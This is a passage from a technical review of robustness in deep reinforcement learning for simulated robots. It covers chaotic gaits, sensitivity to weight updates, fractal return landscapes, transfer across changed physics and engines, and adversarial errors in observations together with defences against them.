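*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) attributes much of the chaos to the reward. The reward for a walking humanoid depends on torso height, torso angle and speed, but not on where the arms are or which leg is forward. Training therefore gives the policy no incentive to correct deviations in the arms or legs, and these can grow. The results on the simple tasks fit this explanation. SAC and TD3 were stable on those tasks, where the rewards favour one fixed position and so leave little room for unpunished deviations.

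Their method starts from a finished policy. They run it from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest return as a reference. Training then continues with a new reward that replaces the old one. At each step, the program finds the point of the reference run closest to the robot's current observation and takes the point after it as the target. If D is the distance between the next observation and this target, the reward is

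r = 1 / ( (κD)² + 1 ), with κ ≈ 2.4

A robot exactly on target earns a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.15 at a distance of 1. Every observed quantity affects the reward, so correcting the arms now increases it too.

They tested this on walker and humanoid tasks in MuJoCo Playground, a newer implementation of the same suite, with three seeds each.

| Policy | λ before | λ after | Return before | Return after |
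|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Walker Walk | 0.066 | 0.005 | 976 | 974 |
| SAC, Walker Run | 0.084 | 0.011 | 759 | 735 |
| SAC, Humanoid Walk | 0.192 | 0.003 | 920 | 940 |
| SAC, Humanoid Run | 0.206 | 0.004 | 282 | 346 |
| PPO, Walker Walk | 0.046 | 0.053 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, Humanoid Walk | 0.012 | 0.005 | 28 | 4 |

The effect is very large for SAC. On Humanoid Walk, the time for a difference of 0.0001 to grow to 1 rises from 48 steps to about 2,700, well beyond the end of the episode. A walking policy probably can't get its exponent below zero, because the state includes the position along the track, which the policy ignores, so a robot that starts a millimetre ahead can stay a millimetre ahead. SAC's exponents after fine-tuning are close to zero.

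The results are much weaker for PPO. Its exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and the exponent on Walker Walk rose slightly, although Young and Pugeault describe a reduction of about a factor of ten for both algorithms.

A policy that follows one recorded run may also have a narrow region of attraction, meaning that it may converge poorly from starting conditions far from those of the recorded runs. The tests used tiny displacements, so they measured how strongly the policy corrects small deviations but not how large a deviation it can recover from.

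### Small changes to the policy's weights

Training changes the policy's weights thousands of times, and each change slightly alters the command in nearly every state. Each change therefore disturbs the robot a little at nearly every step, rather than just once. If the loop enlarges small differences, it should enlarge these too.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single training update can change a policy's return. They trained each of three algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC) 20 times and saved ten policies from each run, 600 in all. They made 1,000 copies of each policy and gave each copy one update based on a different batch of data. Then they ran each copy once, from the same start and without command noise. Everything else was fixed, so any difference in return came from the update. Most of the experiments used Brax, a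 faster simulator with its own versions of Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. An appendix has similar results for four-legged and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

Policies with the same average return had very different spreads. For some, nearly all 1,000 copies scored about the same, while for others most copies did well and a few failed badly. A copy counted as a failure if it scored less than half the most common return. For many policies, the share of failures reached roughly 10 per cent.

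Two SAC hoppers can earn similar returns but differ in how well they withstand an update. One moves in a bent posture, sometimes faster but unsteadily, and often fails after an update, while the other hops upright and rarely does. A normal benchmark score would miss this difference, which seems a strong argument for reporting more than an average, although the 600 policies include some from early in training that nobody would deploy.

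To see how the failures happen, the researchers chose ten failure-prone TD3 policies for each body and paired a good run with a bad one from the same set of copies. In nearly every pair, the two robots collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. For Walker2d, the episode then ended. The failing cheetah got stuck in a state with little reward, though it sometimes recovered and carried on as before. The update had changed the robot's path just enough for it to leave the region from which it could continue, without making its gait generally worse.

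A fragile policy can have a sturdier one nearby. When Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of two policies from the same training run, the blends almost never collapsed, even if the two were hundreds of thousands of updates apart and one was much more fragile. Blends of policies from different runs often passed through very low returns. Rahn and colleagues used this finding to make policies sturdier. Before accepting an update, their program tries out further updates from the new weights and averages the worst resulting returns. If this average is clearly lower than before, the program discards the update. Forty update steps with this filter reduced the share of failures more than forty ordinary TD3 steps did, but checking each step takes many simulated episodes.

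Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a method that needs less computation, also in Brax. They gave PPO a critic that predicts a whole distribution of future rewards instead of one number, and lowered the advantage in states where the distribution had heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme outcomes. With ten seeds, the standard deviation of the return after one update fell from 799 to 196 on Walker2d and from 234 to 58 on Hopper, at similar average returns. On HalfCheetah it rose from 265 to 413. With the new critic but no penalty for heavy tails, Walker2d's standard deviation rose to 1,246.

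### When the return becomes fractal

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) analyzes how the growth of differences affects the way the return depends on the policy's weights. Training algorithms usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99.

Suppose someone changes the weights by a small amount ε. After t steps the states differ by about ε·e^(λt), and the rewards differ by a similar amount. Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, which is the same as e^(t·ln γ). The contribution of step t to the change in return is therefore about

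ε · e^((λ + ln γ)·t)

Since γ is below 1, −ln γ is positive. If λ is smaller than −ln γ, the contributions shrink over time and their sum is proportional to ε. Halving the change in weights then halves the change in return, as expected of a smooth function.

If λ is larger than −ln γ, the contributions grow until the two runs have nothing in common, which happens after about ln(1/ε)/λ steps. All the reward after that point is at stake. Its discounted share is γ raised to that number of steps, which simplifies to

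change in return ≤ constant × ε^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

When the exponent α is below 1, the return can be fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however far one zooms in and has no slope. This is a problem for methods that follow a slope.

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, −ln γ is about 0.01 and α is about 0.1. If ε is 0.0001, the runs separate after 92 steps. Since 0.99⁹² is 0.40, the separation can affect 40 per cent of the discounted return, assuming a constant reward. If ε is a thousand times smaller, the runs separate after 161 steps and the separation can still affect 20 per cent of the return, half as much as before.

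All the walker and cheetah exponents measured for Dreamer V3 are above this threshold of 0.01. All of SAC's are also above it before fine-tuning with GIFT, but most are below it afterwards.

The result gives an upper limit on roughness, so the return can be much smoother than the formula allows. If the reward were the same in every state, the return would be flat however chaotic the movement. The return can also be fractal only if the episode is infinitely long. Wang and colleagues point out that with a finite episode and differentiable dynamics, the return is smooth. But a smooth function can still be too steep and crooked for an algorithm to follow.

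They tested the idea on Hopper with random, untrained weights and a cost based mainly on the height of the torso. They moved the weights in tiny steps along the estimated gradient and plotted the result. With γ = 0.8 the curve was almost a straight line. With 0.9 it became rough, and with 0.99 it had no recognisable slope. The threshold is 0.22 for γ = 0.8 and 0.11 for γ = 0.9, so an exponent between 0.11 and 0.22 would fit.

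Training can make a policy less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a hopper to stand. The return as a function of the policy's weights was fractal around the initial weights and smooth around the final ones, because the policy had learned to hold the hopper steady. Random commands helped training get through the fractal region by averaging the return over nearby actions. Standing is easier to stabilise than hopping, though, and Rahn and colleagues showed that a trained running policy can still be very sensitive to its weights.

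Sensitivity to weights doesn't require chaos either. Wang and colleagues also studied a simulated drone with two propellers, which stays level only if both produce the same force. The drone's dynamics are not chaotic, but the policy's return has a narrow spike at the best weights. When they started from those weights, the policy lost its performance after one round of training and never recovered it. Something similar may explain the "cliffs" that researchers have found around PPO policies, where a small step along the gradient raises the return but a slightly longer one makes it drop sharply. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) suggests that these gradients tend to point in directions where the training objective curves strongly.

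### Wide neighbourhoods

Some training methods favour weights that tolerate small changes. Evolution strategies (ES), like the random search of Mania and colleagues, try random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn more reward. ES therefore maximises the average return of policies with similar weights, and this average is poor for a policy whose return drops sharply when its weights change slightly.

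In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), Lehman and colleagues tested this on MuJoCo's Humanoid. They compared ES with TRPO and with a genetic algorithm, which also changes the weights at random but keeps the best individuals instead of averaging. The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it uses the same kind of noise without directly rewarding tolerance to it. The researchers took policies of similar performance from each method, changed their weights at random and recorded the returns. Returns fell less for the ES policies than for those trained with TRPO, which is gradient-based.

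Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, found the same ordering on tasks outside MuJoCo, including Brax's HalfCheetah, classic control problems and physics puzzles. They measured the width of a policy's neighbourhood as the size of the random change, as a fraction of each layer's weights, at which half of the altered policies no longer solve the task. ES had the widest neighbourhoods, while PPO's were very small. They mainly studied how well a policy keeps old skills when the task changes, and a wide neighbourhood helped because it more often contained a policy that solved both tasks.

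It is less clear that tolerance to changed weights carries over to pushes or a heavier torso. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for a link. A small change in the weights changes the command by roughly J times that amount, where J is the matrix of slopes of the command with respect to the weights. If no weight change up to size E lowers the return, then the command errors produced by those changes don't lower it either. They put the size of the tolerated command error, Δ, at

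Δ ≤ ‖J‖·E + (terms of order E²)

As written, this is an upper bound on Δ, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum tolerance. The argument also covers only errors that some change in the weights could produce, and a sudden push may not be one of them. For changes in the dynamics and the reward, the paper offers an informal argument instead of a proof.

Lee and Yoon add sharpness-aware minimisation to PPO in their experiments. At each update, the program moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the return most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a simple navigation task, ordinary PPO took the shortest path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the modified version kept a safer distance. On MuJoCo's Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they report that the modified version was more robust to changes in commands, dynamics and rewards.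 These results are stronger evidence for the link than the formula is.

*Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar pattern for an ant in another simulator, DFlex. SHAC, a method that computes gradients through the simulator's equations, reached higher peak rewards than PPO. But its return fell faster when the physical parameters changed, and PPO's landscape appeared flatter. PPO is the more robust method here, but its neighbourhoods were tiny in the comparison with ES, so a landscape is only "flat" relative to the alternatives.

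### Chaotic robots that stay up

Two walkers that start in almost the same state can end up half a stride apart while both walk at the right speed. Their joint angles then differ greatly at any given moment, and the difference persists, but neither walker is closer to falling.

A policy can have a low exponent because it failed to learn the task. On the humanoid walking task, PPO's policies had an exponent of only 0.012 and an average return of 28 out of 1,000. Their robots lay on the floor, where their motion is easy to predict. SAC's policies learned the same task, with an exponent of 0.19 and a return of 920. Dreamer V3's policies for the walker standing task had an exponent of 0.17 and a return of 973. Ranking policies by λ alone would place PPO's humanoids above SAC's, even though only SAC's can walk.

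The averages may hide some falls. Young and Pugeault report interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so a policy that falls occasionally could still score 920. They attribute SAC's lower returns on the humanoid tasks to such falls and show one example where the original policy falls over and the fine-tuned one stays upright from the same start. This example is the most direct evidence that chaos can end in a fall. But fine-tuning also trained the policy for longer and taught it to copy its own best run, and either could have prevented the fall even if the exponent had not dropped.

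An irregular gait could plausibly cause falls because it passes through a wider range of poses than a regular one, and some of them may lie close to the edge of the region of attraction. The longer the robot walks, the more chances it has to cross that edge. Hopper has especially little room to tilt because its episode ends at eleven degrees. The sudden missteps in the experiments by Rahn and colleagues look like such crossings. However, the experiments did not measure Lyapunov exponents, and a perfectly regular gait close to the edge could fail in the same way.

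A better test would measure both λ and the largest push each policy survives, across many policies with similar returns. None of these experiments did this. Fine-tuned SAC policies would be good candidates, since on Humanoid Walk λ fell by a factor of 56 while the return changed by about two per cent. If the fine-tuned humanoids survived no larger pushes than the originals, chaos would explain why their movements are hard to predict but not why they fall.

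## Training in one fixed physics and testing in another

A heavier body or a slippery floor changes the effect of every command, which a push does not. Ordinary training keeps mass, motor strength and friction constant, so a policy that adjusts to the robot's weight gets no more reward than one whose commands happen to suit the single weight used in training.

Suppose a 15-kilogram hopper pushes off with a leg force of 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds. About half of that force holds up its weight, and the rest accelerates it upwards:

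take-off speed = (leg force − weight) × time / mass

This gives (300 − 147) × 0.1 / 15, or about 1.0 metres per second, and a flight of 0.21 seconds. If the hopper is 20 per cent heavier, the same push gives 0.69 metres per second and a flight of 0.14 seconds. The foot lands eight or nine commands early, perhaps before the leg has finished swinging forward. The policy observes height and speed, so it can react, but its training included few examples of this combination of pose and speed.

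Weak motors cause much the same trouble as extra mass, because doubling every mass and rotational inertia has nearly the same effect as halving the strength of the motors and the damping of the joints (their resistance to fast movement).

### A hopper on a slippery floor

The floor can only push the foot forward up to a limit:

horizontal force ≤ μ × vertical force

Suppose that late in the push-off the hopper's foot is 0.5 metres behind its centre of mass, which is 1 metre above the ground. The floor pushes the foot up with 300 newtons and forward with 150 newtons. The upward force tips the hopper forward with a torque of 300 × 0.5 = 150 newton metres, and the forward force tips it back with a torque of 150 × 1 = 150 newton metres. The two torques cancel, so the hopper stays level. The floor can supply this much forward force only if the friction coefficient μ is at least 150 / 300 = 0.5.

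If μ is 0.4, the floor supplies only 120 newtons of forward force and the foot slides backwards. The resulting torque of 30 newton metres tips the hopper forward. If we treat the hopper as one rigid body with a rotational inertia of 3 kg·m², its rotation speeds up by 10 radians per second every second. After 0.1 seconds of contact, it has tilted by 0.05 radians and is turning at 1 radian per second. The floor can't slow this rotation once the foot is in the air, and the tilt reaches Hopper's limit of 0.2 radians 0.15 seconds after the foot leaves the floor. The episode ends about 30 commands after the foot began to slip.

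A good policy could respond to a slip by pushing less hard or swinging the leg to counter the rotation. But Hopper's observation doesn't include friction or contact, so a slip shows up only as joints opening unusually fast. In the most similar states from training, pushing hard worked well. If the policy keeps pushing, the foot slides further back and the tipping torque grows.

Shorter strides would be safer. With the foot only 0.3 metres behind the centre of mass, the same balance requires a μ of 0.3, so the foot would grip on both floors. But if the shorter stride slowed the hopper from 2.8 to 1.8 metres per second, its training score would fall from about 3,800 to about 2,800. Training therefore favours the long stride, and the reward includes no penalty for depending on a good grip.

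### Physics as hidden information

In a task with one fixed physics and complete observations, some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness, because the current state contains everything relevant. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this changes when a policy must also work in conditions that its training data leave open. Even if each possible environment is fully observable, the observations don't identify which one the policy is in. The environment's identity then acts as a hidden part of the state, a situation they call implicit partial observability. The best policy has the highest average return over all the environments that remain possible, and it may have to gather information, remember it or hedge.

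One example is a game of guessing an image's label until the guess is right. A policy trained on images with known labels can give its best answer every time, but on a new image it may repeat the same wrong answer forever. A policy with memory would rule out that answer and try the next one.

The hidden fact could be a hopper's mass. A policy can't infer the mass from a single observation, because the eleven numbers include velocities but not accelerations or the previous command. It can estimate the mass roughly from two successive observations and the command between them, because a heavier body accelerates less under the same torque. The table compares four policies using invented returns. The last policy hops cautiously for one second, estimates the mass, and uses the matching gait for the remaining seven seconds.

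| Policy | Light robot | Heavy robot | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait tuned to the light robot | 3,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Gait tuned to the heavy robot | 800 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Cautious gait | 2,500 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| Test, then switch | 3,463 | 2,913 | 3,188 |

A policy without memory does best by hedging with the cautious gait, but a policy with memory can do much better by testing first. If p is the probability that the robot is heavy, the light gait averages 3,600 − 3,200p points and the testing policy about 3,463 − 550p, so testing is worthwhile once p exceeds about 5 per cent. In a simulator that contains only the light robot, p is zero and the second spent testing loses 137 points, so training discards the policy that copes best with uncertainty. Domain randomisation, which redraws the physical parameters between episodes, raises p above zero.

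The argument shows that a brittle policy can be the correct solution to the training problem, in which case a better algorithm would not remove the brittleness. It doesn't show how much a given change reduces return. If the light gait scored 3,300 on the heavy robot, for example, testing would never be worthwhile. Ghosh and colleagues ran their main experiments on video games, so estimates of the effect's size in simulated robots have to come from other work.

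### The cost of a changed body

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in the unaltered versions of five MuJoCo tasks and tested them under other physics. They used 12 seeds per condition, more than most studies in this literature, and 20 test episodes per policy. For Walker2d, they randomly drew the body mass, friction, gravity and a constant wind at the start of each test episode from bell curves centred on the normal values, with a scale parameter setting the width of the curves. PPO's average return was 3,725 under normal physics, 3,229 at a scale of 0.2 and 2,462 at 0.4.

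The walker kept 87 per cent of its average return at the smaller scale and 66 per cent at the larger one, which is a substantial loss. The average of 2,462 may combine good walks with immediate falls, because bodies drawn from a bell curve are mostly close to normal, with a few extreme ones.

Redrawing the physics at every step instead of every episode gave similar returns, 3,134 and 2,529. This is slightly surprising, because rapid changes should partly average out over a stride, while a body that is too heavy under per-episode redrawing stays that way for the whole episode.

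The comparison between algorithms uses the area under the curve of return against scale. A larger area means a higher average return across the range of changes. DDPG is an older algorithm related to TD3. The smaller PPO network has two hidden layers of 16 units each, instead of 64.

| Task | PPO | TRPO | DDPG | PPO, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,648 | 1,929 | 2,316 |
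| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,623 | 1,074 | 1,970 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 2,265 | 1,964 | 3,035 |
| Inverted pendulum | 942 | 676 | 609 | 999 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 6,104 | 2,216 | 8,032 |

No standard algorithm was the most robust on every task. The smaller network beat the usual PPO network on all five tasks, which would fit the idea that large networks adapt too closely to one physics. But the area also rises if a policy scores higher everywhere, including under normal conditions. Results also varied widely between seeds. On Walker2d, the standard deviations were around 600, three times the gap between the two networks.

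### Training return as a guide

If reliance on the training physics raises the score, choosing the policy or algorithm with the highest training return could select a fragile one. Zhao and colleagues tested this with seven variants of PPO. The correlation between a variant's training return and its area under changed physics was −0.42 on Walker2d and Hopper, −0.48 on HalfCheetah, −0.63 on the inverted pendulum and +0.32 on the double pendulum. They conclude that the usual practice of choosing by training return will often pick the least robust algorithm.

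That conclusion is too strong for changes in physics. With only seven points, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of these are, though some of the correlations for sensor and command noise are. Training return was still a poor guide, since a good one would have produced strong positive correlations.

When PPO was trained on Walker2d, its training return and its score under perturbation rose together at first, but the score under perturbation fell as training continued. In the workshop paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues trained ten seeds of SAC on Hopper for three million steps and evaluated the policies throughout, both on the normal task and with reduced friction. The policies earned high returns on the normal task, but their performance dropped significantly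 when friction was reduced.

The friction test multiplied the friction coefficients of all surfaces by the same factor. This was sensible because MuJoCo by default uses the larger of the two coefficients when surfaces touch, so lowering only the floor's coefficient might have had no effect. The mass test was less realistic because it scaled the mass of each body part but not its rotational inertia, which MuJoCo stores separately.

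Rankings can also change, as tests on a much larger simulated body show. In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 22 tasks on a simulated human with 416 muscles, then multiplied the muscles' forces by random factors at scales of up to 0.20. Before this change, DynSyn-SAC, which builds structure into the muscle commands, succeeded in 52.0 per cent of episodes, and DepRL, which improves exploration, succeeded in 48.4 per cent. Across the range of altered muscles, DepRL scored higher, with an area under the curve of 39.8 out of 100 against 34.8 for DynSyn-SAC.

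The success rates include the random noise used in training, so the difference between a method's success rate and its area doesn't exactly measure how much performance it lost. Plain SAC's area (14.5) is even higher than its success rate (12.8). Comparing DynSyn-SAC with DepRL is more useful, since both went through the same tests.

### The same task in another physics engine

Switching physics engines changes many details at once, including how contacts and joints behave. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies in MuJoCo and in Bullet and tested each policy in both. They used 100 seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and engine, and tested each policy 100 times per engine.

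| Task and algorithm | MuJoCo-trained, in MuJoCo | MuJoCo-trained, in Bullet | Bullet-trained, in Bullet | Bullet-trained, in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, TD3 | 199 | 112 | 182 | 2.4 |
| Inverted pendulum, SAC | 199 | 130 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,762 | 401 | 1,488 | 112 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,709 | 1,141 | 1,855 | 95 |

Policies trained in MuJoCo kept between 23 and 67 per cent of their return when tested in Bullet, while policies trained in Bullet failed almost completely in MuJoCo. One likely reason is that Bullet's single pendulum is easier to balance. DDPG policies that had failed to learn to balance it in MuJoCo, with an average return of 17, scored 105 in Bullet without further training.

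Slightly different physics probably doesn't fully explain the returns of 2.4. The standard pendulum task gives one point for each step that the pole stays up, so these returns mean the pole fell within about two or three steps. An unpowered pole that starts nearly upright should last longer, so the policies must have been knocking it over. A difference in how the two versions turn commands into force or present observations could have caused this.

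The results for larger bodies are harder to interpret. The HalfCheetah policies were poorly trained, with negative returns even in the engine they were trained in. For Ant, much of the observation in Bullet consists of dummy values, so a policy trained in Bullet faces unfamiliar inputs as well as unfamiliar physics in MuJoCo.

More than 95 per cent of the TD3 pendulum policies trained in MuJoCo from different seeds earned the maximum return of 200 there, but in Bullet their returns ranged from about 75 to 200. Policies that scored equally well in MuJoCo therefore differed greatly in how much they depended on it.

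### Arms and hands

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested MBPO on Hopper and on Reacher, the two-link arm. MBPO learns a model of the physics and trains its policy partly on the model's predictions. They trained five seeds on each unaltered task, then changed the torso mass and floor friction in Hopper, and the joint damping and gear ratio (the torque that a command produces) in Reacher.

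The unmodified policies lost return under these changes on both tasks. Learning a model didn't prevent this, since the model describes only the training physics. The tested remedy searches for better commands at every step, using pessimistic predictions from the same model. On Reacher, even a search with ordinary predictions recovered much of the lost return, while Hopper generally seemed to need the pessimistic ones. This fits the difference between the tasks, since frequent correction helps an arm but a hopper also needs a margin for error.

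Piano playing requires much more precise contact. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a MuJoCo benchmark in which robot hands play pieces from a digital score. For a two-handed *Clair de Lune*, they perturbed the motor commands, the starting position of each hand, the friction between fingertips and keys, and gravity, which they changed by up to 1.5 metres per second squared (about 15 per cent). PPO's performance fell most when the commands and starting positions changed. Changes to gravity and friction generally mattered less.

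The design of the task may explain this. The policy sets target positions for the joints and a lower-level controller supplies the forces, so the controller can compensate for some of the extra load. The largest shift in starting position, 50 millimetres, is about twice the width of a white key, which is a large error when the task is to hit the right key. The perturbations also seem to have been present during training. If so, the results show how hard each altered task is to learn, rather than how well a policy trained in one physics copes with another.

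### Policies that tolerate large changes

Some policies trained in a single physics cope with a wide range of others. The maximum return on the inverted pendulum task is 1,000. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the smaller PPO network had an area of 999 under changed masses, so it seems to have lost almost nothing. Balancing a pole leaves a lot of room for error. If the cart responds a little too weakly, the pole leans further and the policy pushes harder.

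Sensitivity also depends on which parameter changes. The same researchers found that Walker2d's return fell faster with changes in mass than with wind. At a nominal scale of 0.4, random noise on the robot's commands cut PPO's return to 920, compared with 2,462 under altered physics. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but changed physics is not always the most damaging perturbation.

Robots with more torque per kilogram probably tolerate extra mass best. Stanton and colleagues vary mass up to 16 times normal for Ant but only up to about twice normal for Hopper. This suggests, but doesn't show, that Ant tolerates more added mass, since such a wide range would make little sense if Ant failed at twice its weight. In the standard model files, Ant weighs about 0.9 kilograms and each of its motors can produce 150 newton metres. Hopper weighs about 15 kilograms and its motors can each produce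 200 newton metres, so Ant has over ten times as much torque per kilogram. Ant also has four legs and no limit on tilt, which may also help.

Varying one parameter at a time can make a policy look more tolerant than it is. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) describes Hopper's physics with 11 numbers: the densities of four body parts, the damping and armature (added motor inertia) of three joints, and the friction coefficient. Testing every combination of five values for each number would take about 49 million tests. Varying each number separately takes only 55, but misses combinations such as a heavy torso with weak joints, where each change alone might be harmless. PPO's performance on a three-handed *Für Elise* fell further as Xu and colleagues added more perturbations.

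## Errors in what the policy observes, random and adversarial

A policy can also fail because the readings it receives are slightly wrong, even when the body and the physics are unchanged from training. Sensors are noisy and drift over time, so a real robot's readings never quite match its true state. The policy chooses a command that suits the readings, but the command acts on the robot in its true state.

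### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) Before the policy reads the true state s, an adversary ν replaces it with another state, ν(s):

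command drawn from π( · | ν(s) )

next state = P(s, command)

The reward and the next state still depend on s. The adversary can't report just anything. In the MuJoCo tests, it has to choose a false state ŝ that satisfies

|ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum error allowed in each normalised reading, measured in standard deviations. With a budget of 0.075, each of Hopper's eleven readings can be wrong by up to 7.5 per cent of its standard deviation. If a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, its reading can be off by up to 0.15 radians per second.

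For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, because a policy that is best from every state may not exist. Consider an example with three states and two actions, where action 2 earns a point in state 1 and action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always takes the right action has a discounted return of 100. An adversary that can report any state makes this policy choose wrongly every time, so it earns nothing. A policy that chooses at random earns 50 with or without the adversary, because its choice doesn't depend on the reading. Always taking action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, and no other policy is best from all three states either.

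### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues (2020) also proved a limit on how much return the worst adversary can take away:

loss of return ≤ α × (largest change in the action distribution within the budget)

The change is the total variation distance between the policy's distribution of commands for the true reading and for a false one. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a small error in the original α and corrected it to

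α = 2 × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward, so it hardly matters in practice.

With γ = 0.99, about 100 steps count towards the discounted return. The policy can choose a different command at any of them, and the square comes from the pessimistic assumption that each different command can spoil the rewards of about the next 100 steps.

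This makes the bound very loose. If rewards are never negative, the discounted return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward, and neither can the loss. The bound is lower than this limit only if the action distribution changes by less than 0.005. For a single motor, shifting the centre of the bell curve by an eightieth of its standard deviation reaches that threshold. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is ten times smaller because the horizon is ten times longer.

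The bound also doesn't account for how the body moves, so it doesn't distinguish between a pole on a cart, which is easy to rebalance, and a hopper close to its tilt limit. It gives a reason to keep commands steady when readings change slightly, but it can't predict how much return a particular robot will lose.

### Random errors and chosen errors

The measured losses are large. The table shows the average return of one PPO policy per task over 50 episodes.

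| Task | ε | Correct readings | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors in the observations reduced Hopper's return by 8 per cent and Walker2d's by 3 per cent, while Humanoid's rose slightly. The strongest attack, with the same limit on the size of the errors, reduced all three returns by 77 to 83 per cent. Hopper scored 734 under this attack, which at its usual rate of reward means it fell in less than two seconds.

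A short calculation shows why the gap is so wide. For small errors δ₁ to δₙ in the n readings, the command changes by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the slope of the command with respect to reading i. Random errors have mixed signs and largely cancel. An adversary sets each error to +ε or −ε so that every term pushes the same way. If the slopes are all the same size and the random errors are uniform, the worst change is √(3n) times the typical random one. That is about 6 times for Hopper's 11 readings and about 34 times for the 376 readings of the older Humanoid used here. Humanoid was indeed unharmed by random errors and kept the smallest share of its return under attack.

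Random errors also do less harm than adversarial ones because their direction changes from one timestep to the next, so their effects partly cancel over a stride. An adversary can tip the robot the same way for many timesteps, and in a chaotic gait even a tiny deviation grows exponentially.

The size of the loss from random errors is uncertain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested what appears to be the same Hopper policy and reported a return of 2,101 under random errors, compared with 2,915 in the table. That gap is too large to be chance over 50 episodes, so the two tests probably generated their errors differently. Even the lower figure is about three times the return under the strongest attack.

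### Weak attacks

A policy can look robust because the attacks used to test it are weak. The 2020 experiments included a policy trained with DDPG to balance a pole. With a budget of 0.3, random errors and three of the four deliberate attacks left its return at the maximum of 1,000, but the fourth attack cut it to 92.

One of the failed attacks looks for the false reading that changes the command most. A large change isn't always harmful, since pushing the cart harder in the right direction may still keep the pole up. The successful attack, Robust Sarsa, first trains a network to estimate the long-term return of each command under the given policy. It then looks for a false reading that makes the policy choose a command with a low estimated return.

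Attacks that use PPO's own critic have a different weakness. This critic estimates the value of a state, so the attack finds a false reading with a low estimated value. The policy's command for that reading may still work well in the robot's real state. On Walker2d, this attack lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,589.

### Penalising changes of command

The bound suggests a remedy, which is to train the policy to give nearly the same command for every reading within the budget. Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a penalty to PPO's training objective. For one motor it is

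penalty = κ × Σₛ max over ŝ of ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )² / (2σ²)

where μ is the centre of the bell curve for the command, σ is its standard deviation and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over the states visited in training. For each state, the program has to find the false reading ŝ that changes the command most.

One way to do this is a ten-step search that follows the gradient of the squared difference. The gradient is zero at the true reading, where the difference is zero, so the search adds random noise to move away from that point. It can miss the worst reading. The other way, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds and computes an upper bound on the change, which training then lowers. In both versions, the budget starts at zero and grows over the first three quarters of training.

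| Task | Search: correct readings | Search: strongest attack | Ceiling: correct readings | Ceiling: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,523 | 1,403 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,912 | 2,468 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 6,624 | 6,074 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

Humanoid improved most, keeping 92 per cent of its return under attack with the search version, compared with 17 per cent without the penalty. It also scored higher with correct readings. The researchers repeated each training at least 15 times, and most of the penalised policies were more robust than the ordinary ones. Hopper still lost 60 per cent of its return, perhaps because its narrow tilt limit means it is always close to falling, so even small errors in its commands can topple it.

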